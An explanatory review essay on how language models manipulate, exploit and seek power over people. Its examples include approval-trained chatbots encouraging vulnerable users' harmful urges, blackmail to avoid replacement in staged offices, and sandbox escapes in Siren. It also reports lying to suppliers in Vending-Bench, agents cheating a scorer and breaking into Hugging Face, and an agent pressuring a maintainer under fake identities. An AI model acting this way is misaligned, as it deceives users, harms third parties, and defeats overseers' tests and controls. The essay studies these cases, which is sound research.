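| Therapy talk | Users describe a harmful urge and approve of replies that support it | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
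| Booking help | The booking tool fails, but users can't see the error and dislike hearing about it | To claim that the booking succeeded, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if it had not tried |
| Advice on actions | Users are unsure about a harmful act, and those who go ahead enjoy it and tend to rate later replies higher | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | Users reveal their politics in how they ask | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

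In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to watch the stock so that nobody would notice.

Before training, the model almost always behaved properly, except in some conversations about harmful acts. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because the method finds new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies, and the best-scoring replies often contradicted its safety training. They suggest that the method is good at picking up small differences. A reply that is slightly more indulgent than the rest gets a thumbs-up, and the next round builds on that reply.

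The false booking confirmations are plain deception. The therapy replies are harder to classify because their encouragement is open. They still count as manipulation on the trickery account, because they make a bad plan look sensible, and on Klenk's account, because training selected their wording only for winning approval.

### Singling out the vulnerable

Most people would not approve of a chatbot encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only some users gave gameable feedback. Notes in the model's memory described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

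Some invented ratings show why this pays. Suppose vulnerable users give encouragement a 9 and honest advice a 4, while everyone else gives encouragement a 2 and honest advice an 8. With 2% of users vulnerable, the average scores are:

- 7.92 for honest advice to everyone
- 2.14 for encouragement to everyone
- 8.02 for encouraging only the vulnerable users

The gain from targeting is only 0.1 points, but no other policy scores as high. If the model can't be sure who is vulnerable, encouragement pays once the probability $p$ is high enough:

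$$9p + 2(1-p) > 4p + 8(1-p), \qquad p > \tfrac{6}{11} \approx 55\%$$

The model learned to target vulnerable users even without a description of them as gullible. In follow-up experiments where half the users were vulnerable, Williams and colleagues varied the clues that distinguished them. When the only clue was a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, the model learned to encourage the users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with the description of gullibility, possibly because that description makes a safety-trained model more cautious. When both groups began with identical messages, the model had to infer from the conversation which users were vulnerable. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

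Targeting these users makes the model's behaviour exploitative in the moral sense as well as manipulative. The model's gain is unfair, since it earns a higher reward from them because they depend on it too much to object, and they are the ones harmed. A company that deployed the model would benefit from better ratings. This fits Goodin's account of exploitation. The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might not cover it, since gullibility is not one of the vulnerabilities the Act lists.

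### Remedies that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into every round of training. The data contained examples of good and bad replies, which they used as extra thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model remained harmful in therapy conversations even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it scored better on standard safety tests, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

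They also used a judge, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. They tried a general instruction to spot harm, a longer set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that turned rejected conversations into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best everywhere.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that it had booked a ticket. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. A user would eventually discover that a ticket did not exist, but might never suspect that the model had raised the weather because of a software error. The judge missed many such replies, although it had access to the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding errors as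 an example of deception.

For both therapy talk and political questions, the filter failed in another way. The judge removed most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained were much milder. The model still learned to behave harmfully from these borderline cases, because users still rated the more indulgent of the remaining replies higher.

### Tests that missed the change

The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests of toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of accuracy). When only 2% of users in training were vulnerable, there was no difference from the original model. In one sycophancy test, the user hints at a wrong answer to a quiz question, and the tester checks whether the model's accuracy drops. In another, the user says they like a poem, and the tester checks whether the model praises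 it more. The toxicity test asks the model to finish sentences. A model can pass all three tests and still encourage a lonely gambler to keep gambling.

Williams and colleagues found that the harmful behaviour sometimes spread beyond the situations used in training. For example, a model trained only to advise on harmful acts also lied consistently about bookings. The public tests did not measure this kind of harm.

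Auditors would also struggle to find targeted behaviour through random checks. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user. A judge model could recognise overt harm in therapy talk, but someone would have to run it on conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually don't have.

The model's written reasoning also did not settle whether it intended to manipulate users. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with 10% vulnerable users to write out its reasons before replying. It nearly always claimed that the harmful advice was for the user's own good, even when the researchers made this claim absurd by adding that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. In rare cases, it wrote openly about exploiting the user's weakness. But a model's written reasoning may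 not reflect how it reached its answer. The instructions also pressed the model to keep asking why it wanted each goal, which may have led it to invent motives.

### Can simulated users show what real training would do?

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers built the gameable feedback themselves. Language models played the users, and the prompts determined what those users would like. The experiment can show what happens when a model is trained on such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues concede that some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that consistently failed and harmful acts that led to higher ratings.

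They reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does. The result for 2% of users is important to this defence because, even if most people would never reward harmful encouragement, a small minority might, because they want validation, see only the short-term effects or can't see what the chatbot has done. The reply is convincing for therapy talk, where they tested a mixed population, but for advice on actions they only infer that a model could find the few users who would enjoy the harmful act.

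The model was also small, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest of which has 27 billion, and harmful behaviour increased in those too. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, though all of these models are far weaker than current commercial systems. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not make the models much more harmful, so the experiment did not test slow manipulation.

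For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by Wen and co-authors, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about whether their answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Williams and colleagues argue that ordinary users should be easier to game than paid evaluators, because a model usually knows nothing about the evaluator and so can't target individual weaknesses. The point about targeting seems right. But an evaluator who misses a bug has made a factual mistake, much like the user who can't see the failed booking, so Wen's result is weaker evidence of whether people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to drink.

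A newer test used a reward signal closer to those that companies train on. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined a preference model, which learns from comparisons between replies to predict which one is better. Companies use such predictions as a reward. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

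The researchers chose 360 artificial conversations likely to draw out bad replies, such as ones where the user wants a doubtful claim confirmed or a moral decision made for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and another model judged which ones risked distorting the user's beliefs or replacing the user's judgement. The researchers then took increasingly large samples of the replies to each conversation and picked the one the preference model scored highest. The share of harmful replies among those picked would have risen with sample size if the preference model had favoured them, and fallen sharply if it had reliably scored them below harmless ones, since most sets of 32 would contain a better reply.

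The share hardly changed, so this signal neither encouraged such behaviour, as the simulated thumbs-up had, nor prevented it. Replies also counted as bad much more easily than in the earlier experiment, since a direct answer to a moral question could qualify. Sharma and colleagues found that their judge sometimes treated the same advice differently if the reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". They also only selected among finished replies, so they did not test what a model would learn from many rounds of training.

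### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

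OpenAI explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

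The safety checks failed in much the same way as in the simulations. The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but people in a small user trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update largely for that reason. The trial measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would naturally do well on it.

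This is the strongest field evidence that training can cause the behaviour. The model became noticeably more sycophantic after an update, and restoring the earlier version made its replies more balanced. But the update combined several changes, and OpenAI has not described an experiment that isolated the effect of user ratings, such as training two versions that differ only in whether those ratings count. The episode also doesn't show the kind of targeting found in the simulations. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

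A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI had blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but not with influence like the news recommender's, which left its reader lastingly satisfied with something they would once have rejected.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

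Sharma and colleagues also looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in keeping with their values. This is different from a loss of control over events. Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

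Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% of those about software.

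In the most worrying cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence agencies were following them, or that they were prophets. In others, it called a user's partner toxic or wrote all of a user's romantic messages, which the user seemed to send word for word. Claude rarely made things up outright, and the most common way it risked distorting beliefs was sycophantic validation. Users usually sought this validation and built on it once they received it.

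Some transcripts also showed that harm had followed. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief and, in some cases, had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of it. Another 0.018% contained signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values, such as sending a message Claude had written and then saying "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may not come back to say so.

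The user ratings bear most directly on training. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only where the harm involved actions or value judgements, and those users had often expressed regret.

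Some real user feedback looks gameable, because a person who has adopted a false belief has no reason to give a thumbs-down to the conversation that produced it. Collecting more ratings would not correct this. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. People who want agreement may also give higher ratings in general.

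The study shows that the patterns occur, but not that training on approval caused them. Their frequency in the rated conversations rose sharply around June 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase continued over several months, and the people giving feedback may have changed. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any model.

They also found that disempowerment was more likely when users were vulnerable or emotionally attached to Claude. This resembles the targeting in the simulations, but a simpler explanation is that people in a crisis may ask the model to validate them or make decisions for them more often. A model that treated everyone alike would then harm them more often.

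The rates are rough because Claude models classified the conversations. On a four-level scale from none to severe, the classifier came within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but an error of one level could still turn a mild case into a moderate one. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could not track changes in a person's judgement over months.

### Do people want to be flattered?

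In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. People complained of empty praise and described ways to detect it. One user proposed deliberately bad business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others asked the same question in different ways and noticed that the answer changed to suit them.

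Some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought out affirming replies and said these helped. Noshin and colleagues conclude that trying to eliminate sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Their evidence consists of what users chose to post, so it can't show whether the comfort did people good in the long run. It also can't show what caused the replies. And because the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, it can't show how common the behaviour is.

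People can feel helped without being helped. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and co-authors, in which people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use that found no clear long-term benefits to well-being.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and their makers often earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. In roughly four in ten of 1,200 farewells, the chatbot used emotional pressure. It might say the user was leaving too soon, hint at something they would miss, or act hurt. Some replies ignored the goodbye, and some described the chatbot physically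 holding the user back.

The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with about 3,300 adults in the United States. The most effective ones increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would leave the app. A company that measured only session length would therefore overestimate the value of these tactics.

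These experiments show that emotional pressure can keep people talking, which gives a company that profits from longer sessions a reason to allow it. They do not show how the apps came to use it. A designer might have written instructions for a clingy character, the chatbot might have copied romantic fiction, or training on engagement might have favoured replies that delayed departures. The last possibility is realistic, since Williams and colleagues cite public accounts of companies retraining chatbots on user data, including an interview with the head of Replika, one of the six apps. Telling these explanations apart would require the instructions and training records, or at least versions of the same chatbot from before and after such training. Companion apps can avoid this pressure, since the researchers found none in Flourish, an app designed to support well-being.

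## What have language-model agents done to people and organisations in pursuit of a goal?

Developers now connect language models to email accounts, web browsers and payment systems, and let them work on a task for hours or days. Unlike a companion chatbot, which can influence only the person who talks to it, such an agent deals with people who never agreed to use it, such as a supplier who answers its emails. Researchers first studied how agents treat others in text games, then in staged offices and simulated businesses. Since July 2026 they have also had to investigate what agents did to real people and organisations.

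### Power and harm in text games

In 2023 Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 interactive stories for testing agents. The agent reads a scene, picks one of several actions and earns points for achieving goals in the story. Labels on more than 572,000 scenes mark actions that involve lying, stealing, killing or gaining power, so researchers can see how the agent treated other characters while earning points.

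Power here means the ability to influence the state of the world. It comes in four kinds: physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being, and social influence. An agent's score adds these up over every scene of a playthrough and averages the totals over $k$ playthroughs:

$$\text{Power}(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(E_{\text{energy}} + E_{\text{money}} + E_{\text{well-being}} + E_{\text{influence}}\right)$$

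Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and each $E$ is the total for one kind of power in playthrough $i$. Unlike empowerment, this measure does not count the states the agent could reach next, so a character who inherits a fortune gains power even if the story never lets her spend it. The totals also grow with the length of a playthrough, so an agent that lasts longer can score higher without behaving worse in any one scene.

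Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran several agents through ten of the games. In the last three columns, a player that chooses at random scores 100:

| Agent | Points | Power | Manipulation | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 164 | 167 | 142 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 105 | 98 |
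| Trained for points, then steered at half strength | 15.6 | 96 | 84 | 79 |
| Trained for points, then steered at full strength | 11.9 | 88 | 76 | 65 |
| Llama 2 7B, a small language model | 12.8 | 101 | 100 | 107 |
| Llama 2 7B, told to behave ethically | 12.4 | 99 | 99 | 108 |

The agent trained only for points manipulated other characters 67% more than the random player did. It was not rewarded for manipulation or for power, so it gained power as a means to points. In some stories, gaining power and earning points may be nearly the same thing, since a story about winning a throne is likely to give points for winning it.

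Pan and co-authors' artificial conscience is a separate model that predicts whether an action is harmful. During training, it lowers the value the agent assigns to such actions. This removed 93% of the extra manipulation and reduced the agent's points lead over the random player by only about a tenth.

Mujtaba and colleagues wanted a method that would not require retraining. They leave the trained agent as it is and blend its choices with those of a classifier that disfavours harmful actions:

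$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

If the agent would lie with probability 0.9 and the classifier would allow it with probability 0.1, the blended policy at half strength ($\alpha = 0.5$) lies half the time. The researchers steered a separate copy of the agent against each behaviour, so the figures for manipulation and deception come from different copies. At half strength, the agents manipulated less than the random player but lost four-fifths of the points they had gained from training.

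Telling Llama 2 to behave ethically made almost no difference to how much it manipulated or deceived. But the model barely outscored the random player, so its results are weak evidence about the far more capable agents that companies now use.

### Blackmail in a staged office

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, tested what 16 language models from several companies would do in fictional workplaces when they faced replacement. In the best-known scenario, the model handled a firm's email and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then read that the firm was abandoning that aim, and that the executive who planned to replace the model that afternoon was having an affair.

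Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, but the scenario left them few other ways to prevent their replacement.

The researchers also removed the conflict of goals by stating that the new model would pursue the same aim. Many models still blackmailed the executive in some runs. Blackmail almost disappeared when the model faced neither a conflict of goals nor a threat of replacement. Explicit instructions against such conduct reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

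When the firm abandons the model's aim, staying in operation is an obvious instrumental goal. That explanation is weaker when the replacement would pursue the same aim, because replacing the model would then do little harm to the aim. The model may have valued staying in operation for its own sake, or it may have imitated the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back. The rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

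Blackmail is closer to coercion than to what most accounts call manipulation, because the executive knows the model's goal and how the model is pursuing it. It is also exploitation in the moral sense, since the model uses his secret to its own advantage.

Later Claude models did much better on this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, hardly ever chose blackmail, and by Anthropic's account Claude Haiku 4.5 and its successors never have. But Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it might be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more often.

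*Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents*, in The Free Press Journal, describes a later test by Anthropic, called Siren. The test puts an agent in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit which files, tools and networks it can use. Some tasks are impossible with what the sandbox contains, but useful files and passwords lie just outside. Notes urge the agent to finish quickly but don't give it permission to leave. Claude Mythos 5 misused what it found outside in 25.8% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, Mythos 5.2 in 1.6% and the Claude 5.5 series in 0.6%.

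Simple measures helped far more in Siren than they had with Llama 2. With clear rules about the sandbox and a way to report weaknesses in it, five of the six models showed no misuse and Mythos 5 had a misuse rate of 0.1%. Two models completed about 9% fewer tasks as a result. The misconduct in Siren is intrusion, since the agent can take what it needs without influencing anyone.

### A year of running a vending machine

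In business simulations, an agent makes many choices over a long period instead of working up to a single decision. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on three models that each started with $500 and completed six solo runs of the year. They then played four "arena" games with competing machines at the same location.

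| Model | Average final balance, playing alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
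| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

Models often get prices wrong by accident, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then told a rival supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the rival matched that price. In another run, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's charges. It also described three weeks of dealings with that distributor as "months".

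These are clear cases of manipulation on the trickery account, because each supplier set a price based on a false belief that the model had created. The model had a clear incentive to do this, since every cent the supplier conceded added to its score. But lying was not necessary for success, since GPT-6 Astra finished with the most money and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

Other conduct was closer to exploitation. In a February 2026 edition, Futurism reports, Claude Opus 4.6 sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors desperate for stock. This resembles the sale of the bottle of water in the desert, because the buyers could see the price and needed the goods. A price cartel can wrong customers in a similar way, because its purpose is to charge more than the competitive price, which Wertheimer considers fair.

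Some models also tried to control their rivals. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a plan by Claude Fable 5 to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and then dictate its prices. In its reasoning, the model wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This would have been disempowerment in a strict sense, because the rival would have had less say over its own prices than if Fable 5 had left it alone. The model gave profit as the purpose in the same sentence, so it sought control as a means to profit.

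Newer models have not behaved steadily better. Andon Labs found deceptive and power-seeking conduct in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then reported fewer cartels and no such deception from Opus 4.8, but less than two weeks later Fable 5 used the old tactics again. Opus 5 later made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

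Financial trouble may make agents' behaviour worse. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated economy in which agents ran small businesses, many of which went bankrupt. The pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose and how often they used them. Many of the available tools were harmful, including some for dealing on the dark web, so the experiment shows what agents may choose when given harmful tools, but not whether they would look for such tools themselves.

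Chinese models have shown this behaviour as well as American ones. In a simulated business tender, agents that used models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities to win the contract. They kept deceiving when the experimenters told them to try again, according to a Reuters review in The Straits Times, *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

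In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two non-profit organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the two organisations' findings.

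The test set each agent a security problem, and an automatic program scored the result. One agent concluded that it could not solve its problem legitimately and opened a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Around 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used the board to help one another cheat. They found a general way of cheating within four hours. They mistakenly believed that the scorer would fail any agent that had clearly cheated, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

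The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, and about 700 agents joined it. They obtained data from the company and tried to get deeper into its systems. The most common purpose in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and computing resources that the group could share.

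The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and did not need to change anyone's mind at the company to take its data. Most of their deception targeted a scoring program, which has no judgement to bypass in the sense that philosophers of manipulation mean, though people who relied on the scores would have ended up with false beliefs. The investigators searched for attempts to deceive humans directly and found that agents only rarely seemed to have this motive. A representative example among the worst cases was a proposed code change with a misleading description.

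The agents sought control over other people's computers because it might help them pass a test. Theorists of instrumental goals would expect this, since credentials and shared computing resources are useful for many tasks. Self-preservation played a smaller part than they might predict, as some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer responded.

By agreement with OpenAI, the investigation focused almost entirely on 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The conclusions about motive rest on the agents' written reasoning, which is not always reliable.

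Cheating is common among current models, though rates vary widely. CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts such as finding an answer key or copying a competitor's work. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, the next most honest model, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the problem.

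### Fake identities and a real maintainer

Later the same month, agents in another hacking test targeted people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks, on which agents had to solve security challenges such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving one of the test systems. They stopped all related tests within an hour.

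AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nearly all came from one model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Maintainers, who may be volunteers or employees, decide which changes to accept. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one to approve its change, which the maintainer refused to do. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

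The agent also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them to run harmful code. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

This is manipulation by almost any definition. The false identities were meant to mislead the maintainer about who supported the change, and their number put pressure on him. He could not easily have known that several apparent contributors were one program. This is less clearly exploitation, because AISI does not describe the agent as using any particular weakness or need of his. If he had approved the code, he would have lost some control over his project without knowing it.

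DHInsights contrasts this case with earlier incidents in which machines attacked machines, including a break-in at an outside company that Meta disclosed in August. In both kinds of case, however, the goal came from the test. AISI concludes that the agent acted to solve its assigned challenge, and nobody had instructed it to deceive. The agent turned to the maintainer because it could not get what it thought it needed without his approval.

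A mistake by AISI contributed. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The mistake doesn't explain every case, since in other runs the agent had the information it needed and still took unsanctioned actions. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads. It had assumed that models with safety training would not need such instructions.

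### Are the tests too contrived?

The blackmail scenario is artificial. The model learns of the threat, the secret and the deadline from the same batch of emails, and the secret belongs to the person who decides what happens to the model. Siren is similarly artificial, and Anthropic concedes that its results do not reflect real-world risks. A high rate in such a test is therefore not an estimate of how often an office assistant will blackmail its manager, but it can show that a model has no reliable barrier against doing so.

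A more troubling objection is that the models may be role-playing. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, and they may simply be continuing a story the way such stories usually go. Many human players would also bluff about a rival's quote in a business game, and few people would call them dangerous for it, since someone who bluffs at poker may be honest at work.

Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it had written that the blackmail scenario seemed real, compared with 6.5% when it had written that it was probably in a test. If role-play were the whole explanation, models should behave worse when they think a scenario is fictional. The result is only a correlation, but it gives a reason to fear that tests make models look safer than they are.

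The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that awareness of being tested is much higher than before in that model, which Google released in 2026. He finds mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. In one test, the model decided against sabotage because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That reason would not apply if the model thought nobody was watching.

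A further complaint, that the prompts are leading, is surely right in part but cannot account for all of the behaviour. Vending-Bench tells a model to make as much money as it can, and the blackmail scenario gives it a goal to promote, so the models may only have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. But models that receive the same instructions act differently. Astra got rich without lying, and Opus 5.5 turned down the cartels that Opus 5 had joined. In any case, a shopkeeper who hands negotiations to an agent will probably also tell it to save money, without listing every lie it should not tell.

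Selective reporting is harder to assess. Andon Labs publishes its most striking examples, and three quoted emails don't show how many honest ones the model sent. Even a percentage of all runs in a test can mislead if people hear about the test only because something went wrong in it. In AISI's test, 8% of runs contained unsanctioned actions. If AISI had run 49 other tests of the same size without any such incident, the overall rate would be 0.16%. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

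Bad behaviour can also go unseen in a small number of test runs. The five other models in AISI's test showed none in 44 runs. But if they misbehaved in 5% of runs on average, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no incidents in 44 runs. Disclosure is also incomplete. The Reuters review of more than 200 documents found at least 20 studies or evaluations in which agents that used Chinese models behaved deceptively or tested their limits. Most of the cases came from controlled experiments, and Reuters found no evidence that such an agent had escaped to the wider internet. But Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, cautioned that incidents in China might not become public.

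### What the real incidents add

Some of these objections do not apply to the incidents of July 2026. No researcher wrote the maintainer or Hugging Face into a scenario. The agents found their own targets, chose their own methods and kept going for days. The role-play objection is also much weaker once an agent can reach real people, because the deception affects the maintainer in the same way whether or not the agent is role-playing.

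Although the targets were real, the tasks were artificial. In both cases, developers or evaluators had asked agents to practise hacking, which itself rewards getting past other people's defences. AISI had disabled filters that the public versions of the models have, and it sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. It also says the evidence is mixed on whether the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The incidents therefore don't show how often an agent that books hotels or answers customers would act against the people it deals with.

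The cause of such behaviour is also unclear. An agent might deceive a maintainer because training rewarded persistence at hard tasks, because it had learned the methods of human hackers from its training text, or because it had earned reward for similar cheating before. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said after the break-in that independent investigators would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. The most thorough investigation would remove parts of the training data and check whether the behaviour went away.

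## Would an agent that maximises people's control avoid the problem?

Some researchers have proposed rewarding AI systems for increasing people's empowerment instead of their own. A hospital robot might then help a nurse for the same reason that the companion in the dungeon game protected the player.

### The case for rewarding human empowerment

An assistant usually tries to work out what a person wants and then provide it. If it guesses slightly wrong and pursues that guess vigorously, it can do a lot of damage. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment doesn't have to guess. If the nurse is stuck behind a locked door, opening it helps her whether she is going to the pharmacy or the car park.

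Advocates also argue that instrumental convergence can help people. If money, health and knowledge are useful for almost any goal, an agent can serve people's long-term goals by giving them more of these things, even if it doesn't know what the goals are or they later change. Unlike the news recommender, such an agent isn't directly rewarded for changing what people like. It has a reason to tell them the truth, since people who know how the world works can control more of it. It also has a reason to obey them, because an obedient robot is another thing they can control.

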